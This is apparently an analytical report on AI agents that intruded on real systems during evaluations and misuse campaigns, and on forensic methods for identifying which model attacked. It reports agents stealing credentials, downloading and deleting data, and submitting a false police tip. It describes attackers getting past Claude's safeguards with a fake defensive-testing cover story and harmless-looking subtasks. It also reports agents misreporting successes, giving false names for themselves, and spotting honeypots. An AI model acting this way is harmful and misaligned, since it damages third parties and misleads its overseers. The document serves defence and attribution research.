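Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the test allowed the attack. It became much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In July, Anthropic had treated the research model's decision to stop as encouraging. But that model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

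The reported damage also became more severe. According to the July report, Opus 4.7 took credentials and gained access to a database. In September, Anthropic wrote that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The company that lost the records could presumably have disclosed this earlier if it had noticed the intrusion, but it had not, and nobody outside knew which company to ask.

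These revisions are a reason to treat any developer's first statement as provisional, especially about the agent's motive. To learn why an agent attacked, a victim may have to wait for experiments that only people with access to the model can run.

By September METR had agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks. The agreement gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information.

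### Who was responsible for the tests

Irregular's account focuses on the website that shared a name with a fictional company. The test simulated a malicious employee trying to steal data from a medium-sized firm. Irregular says it normally checks that an invented name does not belong to anyone, but this domain was obscure and its initial review missed it. The instructions included the internal addresses of the simulated target, but in a handful of runs, models went to the real domain instead.

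Irregular also says that different models attacked this domain and that the incident involved several of its customers. OpenAI's description of its own case closely matches this account. Models from two or three developers may therefore have separately broken into the same small website.

If so, the victim would have found it very difficult to attribute the intrusions. They would probably have come from the same testing environment and had the same apparent purpose, so an analyst would naturally have looked for one persistent attacker. The techniques might not have distinguished the models either, since Irregular says that most leading models could easily exploit the site. Investigators could have traced the traffic to the testing firm or its hosting company, but would then have needed the test records to tell one developer's model from another's.

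The operator may also have differed between the incidents. Anthropic says its incidents occurred in tests it ran itself, using its own instructions to the model and an environment Irregular had built. OpenAI says Irregular ran the tests of OpenAI's agent. By these accounts, Anthropic was both developer and operator of the Claude agents, while OpenAI was only the developer of its agent.

The companies also divide the blame differently. Meta attributes the misconfiguration to Irregular. Anthropic attributes it to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and says both could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. Irregular writes that internet access "was unintentionally made available", without saying by whom. Senator Blunt Rochester's letter raises questions about Meta's own safeguards and containment. Those questions are reasonable, because hiring a contractor does not explain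 why Meta failed to check the contractor's network.

The records were also split between companies. Anthropic could search its own transcripts, whereas OpenAI's statement relies on Irregular's investigation for what OpenAI's model did with the stolen credentials. Irregular notified OpenAI two days after Anthropic notified Irregular, so Anthropic's search very likely led to the discovery of OpenAI's case. Only Irregular could compare incidents across all its customers.

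Irregular was also the last to give a full account. It says it waited until the relevant customers had commented publicly, out of respect for their processes. A contractor may owe its customers that, but it means a customer that stays silent may never appear in the public record.

Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked the firm whether the problem had affected anyone besides the three known developers. A spokesperson said that the investigation was continuing and that the firm could not "go into further details". Irregular said there were "no current open issues" but declined to clarify whether "issues" meant faulty settings or undisclosed intrusions. Neither the firm nor the developers answered Martin's questions about contact with law enforcement or possible legal action by victims.

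In its later account, Irregular wrote that it had ensured the affected parties received notice, but gave no dates and no total number of incidents. It described the public disclosures as "not materially separate incidents" because, it said, they came from a single evaluation scenario. That cannot be right for all of Anthropic's cases, since Anthropic reports that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario, and the PyPI attack had nothing to do with a shared company name.

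In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. He also complained, "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The article contrasts the post with the AI Security Institute's report on its own test, which named the models, counted the incidents and gave the times of detection.

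The institute's case also shows how one developer's agent can make the evidence about another's misleading. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. GitHub could reasonably have assumed that a single token meant a single user. The institute could tell the agents apart because it had run both.

### The Philadelphia police tip

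On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a further group of cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. The first is plainly an intrusion under the definition used here, and the third may be. Submitting a form that anyone can submit misuses a website but is not a break-in.

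Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the four earlier ones and says that those it had identified had minimal effects. Some involved US federal, state and local agencies, all of which it notified. Anthropic left out the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

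One of the affected organisations gave its own account. On 18 July, Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, on sale since 2025, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved killing.

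Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, describes the department's anger at not being told for months. The delay includes the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to report it. In the July hacking cases, notification took only three days once Anthropic identified the incidents, and nearly all the delay was in detection.

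After Anthropic contacted the police, they found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never seen by an investigator. This confirmed Anthropic's account from the victim's side, which outsiders have not been able to do for the companies in the Irregular cases. But the police had no reason to look for the tip until Anthropic told them about it, and a false tip from an AI model looks much like a false tip from anyone else.

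## GTG-1002: a developer names the state behind its model's intrusions

In September 2025, ten months before the intrusion at Hugging Face, Anthropic found that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations. The company knew at once which model was involved because the requests came through its own service, but it had to work out who was sending them. On 13 November, Anthropic announced that the operator was a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002.

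According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a handful. Anthropic spent ten days determining the extent of the campaign. It banned the accounts it found, informed the authorities and notified affected organisations "as appropriate".

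### How the people and the model divided the work

The operators had built a framework that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and passed them to Claude as routine technical requests. They also told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. People chose the targets and approved the move from scanning to attacking, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic puts the number of human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval.

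The percentages are less precise than they look, because Anthropic does not explain what it was measuring. If it was measuring time, that example would put the human share anywhere from about 1% to 14%. The estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the framework. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part and said that people had done it. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI.

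Anthropic cites the campaign's speed as part of its evidence that the model acted autonomously. At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than a person could type. (The company first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.) Speed shows only that software was sending the requests, and hackers have used fast scripts for decades. The transcripts would be much better evidence that Claude was deciding what to do next, but Anthropic did not publish them.

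### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic could see the campaign against all 30 targets, including the failed attempts, while each victim could see at most one intrusion. Anthropic could also see the accounts and instructions behind the attempts, including the cover story that the operators had given Claude. Hugging Face had thousands of recorded actions but no instructions, so it could not tell whether they came from a criminal or from a test gone wrong.

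A company that hosts a model can also see preparations that never reach a victim. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. In 69% of them, the user asked Claude to help develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network. If someone writes malware with Claude and later runs it without Claude, the victim may find no sign that a model was involved.

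Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude. It says the evidence suggests that GTG-1002 handed its access to other teams after the first intrusions. If those teams worked without Claude, Anthropic could not have seen what they did.

The logs were also unreliable about what the attack had achieved. Claude often overstated its findings, sometimes reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. A transcript that reports a successful break-in therefore does not prove that one happened. Anthropic says it validated a handful of intrusions but does not explain how. The victims' records would be the best check.

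An account also does not necessarily identify the person using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys and mixed the requests with the legitimate owners' traffic. An investigator who assumed that a key's owner had sent the requests would have blamed someone whose key had been stolen. Another criminal group sold its customers what they thought was discounted access to Claude, but secretly sent their requests to a different model. So even an attacker can be wrong about which company's model carried out the attack.

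### The case for China

Anthropic's full report stated without qualification that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, while its summary said the company assessed this "with high confidence". Neither document defined "high confidence". The US intelligence guide that the Congressional Research Service follows uses the term to mean that there is no viable alternative.

In December, Logan Graham of Anthropic testified under oath that the Chinese Communist Party had sponsored the group, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). In a September 2026 report, Anthropic called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored". The company may just have adopted a more cautious style, since it also used "suspected" for other groups in the report.

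The original report gave no reasons for blaming China. Klein gave CyberScoop several:

- The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers.
- Its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security.
- It worked mostly from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday.

He said there was further evidence that he could not divulge.

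The campaign's activity probably followed office hours because people had to start each attack and approve its main steps. The hours alone don't single out China, which shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore and Perth, but the holiday is more specific. A private Chinese hacking firm would keep the same hours and holidays as the ministry, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is close to 1. The timing therefore points to China but does little to show whether the state was responsible.

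The choice of targets is more direct evidence of which state was responsible, but many intelligence services and some criminals would be interested in technology companies and government agencies. The list of 30 targets might be much more informative than these broad categories, but Anthropic has not published it.

A later case shows how hard it can be to infer a sponsor from targets. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described a group in Hunan province that scouted foreign government networks and collected material "aligned with state intelligence priorities". Two of its operators were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. All of the group's hands-on intrusions were against victims inside China. The students could have been working for the state, hoping to work for it, or building a portfolio.

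The overlap in infrastructure could be the best evidence. If GTG-1002 used servers that other investigators had already tied to the ministry, a coincidence would be unlikely. But Anthropic has not said which earlier groups it means or what they had in common with GTG-1002, so outsiders cannot tell whether the match was a server that few others use or a practice that many groups follow.

Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, raised a different objection with CyberScoop. She found it odd that Chinese state hackers with access to their own private models would use a major American one, whose provider was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted publicity, as a message to Washington. This is possible, but the group may have found Claude better at the job. The choice also looks less odd now that Anthropic has reported, in 2026, that an espionage group it linked to Russia used Claude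 against Ukrainian and European targets.

Other investigators have made more modest claims. OODA Loop describes an August 2026 report by the firm Dream on a campaign in which as many as eight agents attacked government agencies, probably in Taiwan. Dream found strong evidence that the operators used simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, but it did not name a group or a sponsor.

### The dispute over the evidence

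Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the GTG-1002 report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers or the signatures of its tools, that other organisations can look for in their own logs. Murray (2025) explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders could not tell without these indicators whether the same campaign had hit them. He contrasts the report with an advisory on Chinese espionage from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) adds that Anthropic had not disclosed how it learned of the attack, how it identified the hackers, or whom they had targeted.

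Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited the company with disclosing the campaign but wanted prompts, code samples and details of what had failed. Her questions were mostly about how much the AI had contributed. Publishing prompts might answer those questions without helping to show that the operators worked for China.

The same is true, to a lesser extent, of indicators. They would let other companies confirm that the campaign had happened and perhaps find more victims. They would support the claim about China only if they also matched something already known about a Chinese group.

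Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. This partly answers Murray's complaint, because those organisations could search their own systems, but it does little for a small company outside the agreements. The public must also rely on recipients to say so if the evidence is weak, though sharing agreements often restrict what recipients can say. Governments also withhold evidence when they blame another state, as they did over NotPetya.

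Some critics suspected a commercial motive. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the announcement "a marketing stunt". TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports a suspicion that the announcement was meant to exaggerate what AI can do or play up the race between the United States and China.

The suspicion of a commercial motive has some basis. Anthropic argues in its report that the abilities that helped the attackers also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense", which is a reason to buy it. But Anthropic also reports that the attackers fooled Claude with a simple cover story and that the model invented results, which is poor advertising. The commercial motive is a better reason to doubt the claims about autonomy than the claim about China, since an attack by a criminal gang would have demonstrated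 Claude's abilities just as well. Still, a hostile state probably attracted more attention in Washington than a gang would have.

China rejected the accusation at a press conference on 14 November. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the specifics but called such accusations groundless and lacking in evidence (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). The denial is of almost no use to an investigator, because China would probably have issued it whether or not the group worked for the state. Western critics were also complaining about the lack of evidence, so that objection is harder to dismiss.

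### Congress repeats the claim

The accusation soon appeared in official documents. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) cited Anthropic's high-confidence assessment when it asked the company to testify. Senators Hassan and Ernst quoted the same assessment in a letter urging federal action. At the December hearing, members of both parties spoke as though China's responsibility had been established.

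All three accounts of the claim relied on Anthropic, so they don't independently corroborate it. No government or victim seems to have published its own evidence about GTG-1002. Later details also come from the company, including the June 2026 report by Guru and colleagues that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Graham's testimony adds a little weight because lying to Congress is a crime, but it could still contain honest mistakes.

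Anthropic has since become more open about other cases. Its September 2026 report includes indicators of compromise for several groups, as well as snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Anthropic also identifies the Russian-linked group more specifically. It gives one operator's online handle, says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group, and notes that Microsoft had described the same method of stealing data through hotel wifi. Other investigators can compare these details with their own records, and publishing similar details would be a reasonable standard for GTG-1002 too.

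The same report warns that sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation, because AI lets individuals do what once took a skilled team. This weakens any argument that the GTG-1002 campaign was too advanced for anyone but a state. Klein did not include that argument in his stated reasons, and the original report says the group relied mostly on open-source tools. But it also calls the operation "highly sophisticated", so readers could easily have concluded that only a state could have run it.

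### BOSSAI: reading the operator's own server

In November 2026 the security firm Acronis attributed a group of attacking agents without help from a model's developer, after finding the operator's server. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that the server looked at first like a badly configured development system. It held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the operator's command history, hacking tools, credentials and victims' data.

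Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a single operator in Taiwan who aimed 12 agents at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks*, the agents' jobs were to manage infrastructure, scan, exploit flaws and write reports. They collected data from or got into about ten organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand. Acronis was highly confident that the operator was one person in Hualien City.

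The files also showed that commercial models helped him build the system but repeatedly refused to look for flaws or attack anyone, and some asked for proof that the work was legal. He turned instead to "abliterated" models, which have had their safety training removed, and ran them on machines he controlled. These models carried out nearly all of the attacks.

The refusals are relevant to one of the doubts about GTG-1002. Dan Tentler, a security executive quoted by both heise online and TechRadar, did not believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else, and the BOSSAI operator could not. But GTG-1002 told Claude that the task was legitimate security work and split the attack into harmless-looking pieces, whereas the BOSSAI operator had no proof of authorisation to offer. Acronis says it is unclear what the models would have done if he had forged some.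 The two cases are therefore compatible, though BOSSAI does not confirm Anthropic's account.

Acronis had a fuller view of its operator than Anthropic had of GTG-1002, because it could see his use of several models. The Hacker News reports that the agents did not communicate with each other, so he pasted one agent's output into another. A company hosting one of the models would have seen only the work that passed through its own model.

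Even so, the agents' records contained many mistakes. One scanning tool reported a critical flaw at Taiwan's disaster-response centre that did not exist. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) reports that some agents recorded failed attacks as successes. Acronis says in its summary that breaches led to the theft of medical data, but in its detailed account of a Taipei patient platform it says only that the records were exposed.

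### The police investigation

Acronis published its findings on 4 November. On 12 and 13 November, Taiwanese investigators searched eight addresses, some in the Hualien area, and seized computers and phones. According to Radar Digital, the investigators named BOSSAI as the system behind the attacks. Three people are under investigation, and courts have authorised the detention of two.

This supports Acronis' account, and no public evidence supports Anthropic's in the same way. The police have powers that a security firm lacks, and their own investigation also led to Hualien. That investigation may not have been fully independent, since the police searched a week after Acronis published. Having three suspects also fits poorly with the theory of a lone operator, although one person could have run the agents while the others handled the data. Radar Digital stresses that neither Acronis nor the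 police have shown that the three took part in all the attacks, and none of them has been convicted.

The agents attacked Taiwan's ambulance and fire services, its disaster-response centre and military systems abroad. Investigators suspect that the hackers sold records of cardiac arrests to funeral companies, which could then contact the families shortly after a death. An analyst who saw only the list of targets might well have suspected a hostile state, most obviously China, which is a reason not to read too much into targets.

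### When no developer holds the logs

Anthropic could stop GTG-1002 from using Claude by closing its accounts, and it had a list of targets to warn. Nobody could cut off the BOSSAI operator's access to the models he ran himself, or warn their targets in the same way. According to The Hacker News, Acronis did not say whether anyone had told the affected organisations.

Identifying the model from its traces would have helped little in finding him, because neither the developer that trained it nor whoever removed its safety training would have had a record of his requests.

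The companies that hosted the operator's servers might have been more useful. The suspects allegedly ran BOSSAI on rented servers abroad, so the victims' logs would probably have pointed outside Taiwan, but a hosting company may have payment details and login records for whoever rented the machine. The operator's move to local models hid the attacks from the providers of hosted models, but any provider whose model refused his earlier requests could still have evidence, including his descriptions of what he wanted to attack.

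Acronis would have had far less evidence without the exposed server. Investigators find only careless operators this way, so BOSSAI is a poor guide to how often they can identify someone who uses open-weight models. A more careful operator could have run the same agents and left little more than a rented server's address.

Using local models kept the BOSSAI operator's activity out of a developer's logs, but Acronis found that they were less effective than the commercial ones and that their errors made his work harder. While that gap remains, a capable attacker has a reason to use a hosted model and risk being caught, as GTG-1002 did. If open-weight models become good enough for the job, fewer attackers will need to take that risk, and developers will be able to identify fewer of them.

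## Experiments on whether a model can be recognised by its behaviour

Acronis found the BOSSAI operator because he had left a server exposed, and OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents through stolen credentials. Without that kind of luck, a victim has only the intruder's behaviour as evidence. Experiments from 2026 show that software can tell AI models apart by their behaviour, with accuracy above 90% in the best conditions. Those conditions usually include a known harness, a complete list of suspects and earlier samples from every suspect. When one of these is missing, accuracy can drop to chance.

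Even a perfectly accurate test would identify only the model, not who was running it. Detecting that an AI acted at all is a separate and usually easier problem.

### Honeypots for AI intruders

A honeypot is a decoy computer that a defender leaves exposed to study whoever attacks it. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) put deliberately vulnerable servers online and planted instructions in them for language models. An ordinary attack script would ignore these instructions, and a person would be unlikely to follow them. Reworr and Volkov also measured response times, presumably because a model can answer an unexpected question faster than a person can type.

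In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents, or about one per million attempts. When agents are this rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real detections. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 ordinary attempts would have produced about 81 false alarms, about ten times the number of potential agents. Combining two tests reduces the risk of false alarms, but the eight should still be described only as potential agents.

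The count is too old to show how common AI intruders are now, and planted instructions have become less useful. Pasquini and colleagues tested a published instruction to send the name of the agent's model to a particular address, using agents that ran five different models. In 30 attacks, the agents sent something to the address 27 times, such as an empty message or "test-model", but never the model's true name. The instruction could therefore still reveal that a language model was present. But every agent recognised it as attempted manipulation, and in 12 of the 21 attacks that the researchers assessed, the agent concluded that it was in a trap. One told its operator that the server existed to collect agents' fingerprints.

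Agents can also spot a honeypot without being provoked. *Rouxii* (2026) reports that three attack agents that had not been told what a decoy looks like gave well-founded verdicts on between 11% and 19% of the honeypots they engaged. They typically noticed something that a real service would not do, such as accepting any password. According to Pasquini and colleagues, one of these agents recognised 97% of open-source honeypots once its instructions listed the warning signs. A careful operator can therefore steer agents away from decoys, so the activity that honeypots record may come mostly from careless operators.

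Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to fund research on honeypots for agents, and they want existing honeypot operators to start recording agents' activity. Such recordings would help researchers understand real attacks, but would be less useful for identifying the model behind an attack, because recordings of unknown intruders are not labelled with the model used.

### Questioning a model and watching one

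Early work on identifying models relied on asking them questions. Researchers call this active fingerprinting, because the investigator controls what the model receives. LLMmap, a method from 2024, sends eight chosen questions to a chatbot or similar application and classifies the answers. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) reports LLMmap's accuracy as over 95% across 42 model versions.

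Active methods now exist for agents too. Wang, Xie and colleagues designed one in *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) for customers who suspect that a provider is secretly serving a different model from the one they paid for. The customer gives the agent three pairs of small coding tasks. In one pair, the first test of the code either runs normally or fails with a temporary error, and the researchers record whether the agent tries again or looks for the cause. In another, a test may contradict the written instructions.

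The method converts the six runs into 272 numbers and compares them with earlier samples from 24 models. It identified the right model 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the harness. LLMmap, retested through the same three harnesses, was right 45% to 57% of the time. A harness adds its own instructions and tools, so answers that distinguish models in a plain chat may no longer do so.

*AgentTrace* (2026) also relies on inputs that the investigator chooses. These probes make an agent call a tool, and the investigator examines what the agent passes to the tool and how it responds to errors. The method then picks a model from a known list of candidates.

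A victim can do none of this during an intrusion, because the operator has already given the agent its task. The victim can only watch, which researchers call passive fingerprinting. It also sees less than a customer does, because the agent's messages, reasoning and tool calls stay on the operator's side. The victim sees only their effects, such as a web request or a command on one of its servers. Pasquini and colleagues call this setting "blind". High accuracy in an active test is therefore weak evidence that a victim could identify the model as accurately from its logs.

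### How a classifier learns to recognise a model

The browser experiment by Lugoloobi and colleagues is passive and shows the usual method clearly:

1. **Collect traces.** Fourteen models each attempted 1,050 tasks, answering questions on Wikipedia or choosing products on Amazon. A script in the pages recorded every click, keypress and scroll, with its time.
2. **Extract features.** The researchers reduced each session to 41 numbers, including the average time between clicks, how far the agent scrolled and how often it went back a page.
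3. **Train a classifier.** They gave it labelled sessions from half the tasks and used another quarter to choose settings. The best classifier was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.
4. **Test on unseen tasks.** The classifier then had to name the model behind sessions from the remaining quarter.

The classifier's F1 score was between 73% and 79% on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing. An F1 score falls when the classifier misses a model's sessions or attributes other models' sessions to it. Better models were not easier to recognise. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the most questions correctly on one set but was among the harder models to identify, while the weakest model was among the easiest.

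Timing was the most useful feature, so the classifier may have been recognising the software or hardware the models ran on. The researchers tested for an effect of software by running three open-weight models on two serving programs. A classifier trained on one program still scored 83% to 84% on the other, so the serving software does not explain the result. They did not vary the hardware, so an intruder's pauses could still partly reflect the machine its operator rented.

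Any accuracy figure in this field depends on the number of candidate models and the length of the session. On two of the task sets, the score was about 97% with two candidates and 74% to 78% with all fourteen. The average score was 27% after ten recorded events, 56% after 50, and 72% after 100, which was nearly as good as with the whole session. Hugging Face's log of more than 17,000 actions would have been long enough, but a victim that blocks an intruder early may have recorded too few events to identify the model.

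Someone who wants to find the developer may not need to know which of its models was responsible. But when the researchers grouped the models into ten families, the score rose by only one to three percentage points, so most mistakes must have been between models from different families. Some of those families share a developer (Google had three of the ten), so identifying the company might be somewhat easier than identifying the family.

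### Commands, actions and writing

Browser sessions are only a rough guide to break-ins. Pasquini and colleagues describe a closer match, an experiment called Trace. It identified each attacking agent's model family from the commands the agent ran on a honeypot, and was right in 98% of sessions. Victims often have records of such commands. The result also helps interpret the experiment in which every run of Claude Opus 4.6 opened its attack in the same way, because it suggests that models from different developers leave different patterns of commands. But Trace covered only seven models, each from a different family, and a single hacking exercise. The test sessions also closely resembled the training sessions, which made the test unusually easy.

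The order of an agent's actions can help identify it, even without the commands. Oderinwale (2026, *Agent trajectories as programs*) took public records of ten agents fixing software bugs and reduced each step to a type, such as reading a file, editing it or running a test. A classifier named the right agent for 85.7% of unseen records, compared with 11.1% by chance. Claude 4, for example, followed one file read with another at five times the comparison rate.

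These agents differed in their harnesses as well as their models, and the most rigid harnesses were almost perfectly recognisable, so part of the 85.7% comes from recognising harnesses. The two most easily confused agents ran in the same harness but used models from competing developers, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Oderinwale found that models released at about the same time tend to behave alike, which makes it harder to tell current models apart.

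Intruders often leave code behind, which can also serve as evidence. Oderinwale builds on earlier research that identified coding style from the structure of programs. An investigator could apply the same idea to scripts like those in the RubyGems packages, which a commercial detector could identify only as AI-written.

The experiment by Pasquini and colleagues is the closest to a real victim's position, with the important difference that they built the target to draw out evidence. To get credentials from their decoy services, an agent had to fill in forms, for example by explaining a planned change to a power substation. Fifteen models attacked the target, running in up to four harnesses and pursuing seven kinds of goal, including stealing passwords and leaving a way back in. The classifier counted sequences of two to five characters in what the agent wrote, averaged the counts, and picked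 the model whose earlier writing was most similar.

Using this text alone, the classifier named the right model in 36% to 54% of attacks. The figure was lowest for attacks with a kind of goal that was missing from the training data. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time, so the models clearly have recognisable styles. On one decoy, however, the classifier was wrong more often than right in every test.

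The researchers identified models much more accurately when they also made agents state which model they were, on the pretext that the service needed to know. They used that statement first and the text as a fallback, and named the right model in 90% to 92% of attacks.

| Experiment | Evidence | Candidates | Features and classifier | Accuracy | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Clicks, keypresses and timing on websites | 14 models | 41 features; XGBoost | 73–79% (F1) | New tasks of the same kind, same harness |
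| Wang and colleagues | Complete records of chosen coding tasks | 24 models | 272 features; comparison with each model's earlier samples | 91–99% | New runs of the same tasks, same harness |
| Oderinwale | Order of actions while fixing bugs | 10 agents | Sequences of action types; simple classifier | 85.7% | Unseen records from the same agents |
| Pasquini and colleagues, text only | Writing that a decoy demanded | 15 models | Character sequences; most similar model | 36–54% | Includes unseen goals and unseen harnesses |
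| Pasquini and colleagues, text and stated name | The same, plus the agent's own answer | 15 models | First plausible name, then text | 90–92% | Includes unseen goals and unseen harnesses |

Few victims will have a decoy like this in the right place. Ordinary servers do not prompt intruders for written explanations, so the figures near 90% describe what a prepared defender could achieve. A company reading its logs after an intrusion should expect lower figures.

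### What agents say about themselves

The decoy experiment also produced the best evidence so far on how much to trust the name an agent gives. Of the agents' 16,925 declarations, 7,854 (46%) named something other than the model that was running, although nobody had told the agents to lie. The false names were mostly those of older models that companies no longer serve. Of the 15 models, 13 claimed at least once to be a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 12 claimed to be GPT-4o. An agent running Grok 4.6 gave 41 different names in a single attack, including its own.

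Pasquini and colleagues handle this by keeping a list of common false names and accepting the first name that is not on it. The rule was right in 89% of attacks, compared with 76% when they took the first name offered. It works because false names are predictable, and an operator who knew about it could choose a less predictable false name.

These results show that other developers' models readily use OpenAI's name, which weakens the "oai" names on the RubyGems packages as evidence. However, the decoys encouraged agents to try other names by rejecting those that gave no name or an obviously false one, whereas the RubyGems agents put "oai" in package names that could have been anything.

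### Recognising the harness

Network traffic tends to identify the software around a model better than the model itself. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) recorded how web agents set up encrypted connections, what their web requests contained and how they behaved on a page. The researchers ran three open-source agents on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so differences between those three must come from the software. A victim can record the connection setup and the requests from an ordinary connection, but these may reveal only which browser or download program the agent used.

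Pasquini and colleagues found ways to identify the harness from its fixed settings. Hermes Agent, for example, shortens anything that looks like a secret key before the model sees it. If a decoy exposes a key and the agent tries to log in with a shortened version, the defender has a strong clue that the harness is Hermes Agent. Harnesses also have different time limits, so the decoy takes 150 seconds to answer a request that should be quick, and the defender records when the agent gives up. Using rules written before the test, the researchers picked the right harness out of four in 92% of attacks.

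The harness is even weaker evidence of who is responsible than the model is, since anyone can download the popular harnesses and an attacker can change their settings. Knowing which harness was used helps mainly because a model's habits can look completely different in another one.

### When the right answer is missing from the list

Most of these classifiers always choose a model from their list. If the true model isn't on the list, the answer will be wrong, and the investigator can't tell this from the answer itself.

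Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time when the true model is on its list, and investigators use it on 1,000 intrusions. If half the intruders used a model that is not on the list, the classifier gets all 500 of those cases wrong and 475 of the other 500 right. Its accuracy across the 1,000 intrusions is therefore 47.5%, compared with the advertised 95%.

A better classifier can answer "unknown". Wang and colleagues tested one with a list of 16 models, leaving out others from the same families. In one harness, it correctly named 75.8% of samples from listed models but wrongly gave a listed model's name to 15% of samples from unlisted ones. In the same 1,000 intrusions, half of them by listed models, it would produce 379 correct names and 75 false ones, so a name would be right about 83% of the time.

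| Share of intruders whose model is missing from the list | Answers that are right, if a 95% accurate classifier must always choose | Names that are right, if the classifier can answer "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 98% |
| 50% | 48% | 83% |
| 90% | 10% | 36% |

The last column slightly overstates the system's performance. It is calculated as if the system answered "unknown" whenever it failed to name a listed model correctly, but it sometimes gave a wrong name instead.

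An investigator has to estimate the share in the first column from the case, because no experiment can supply it. The share could be high, since the lists in these studies contain at most 24 models and an intruder could use an older model, a privately modified one or, as mostly happened in the Hugging Face intrusion, one that its developer has never released.

A weak classifier can still help if other evidence has produced a suspect. On one decoy, the text classifier of Pasquini and colleagues was right 54% of the time. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the other 14 models, it would pick any particular wrong model about 3.3% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 16. An investigator who thought there was a 50% chance that model A was responsible would raise that estimate to about 94% if the classifier also picked A. The ratio would be lower if the alternative suspect were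 a model with a similar style. The calculation would not apply if the alternative were not among the 15 models the classifier chooses between.

### New harnesses, tasks and instructions

Changing the harness reduced accuracy more than any other change in these experiments. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier on six models in one browser harness and tested it on the same models in another. It scored between 10% and 21%, when guessing would score about 17%. Training on both harnesses brought the score back to between 74% and 81%, so an investigator can overcome the problem with samples from the harness used in the intrusion.

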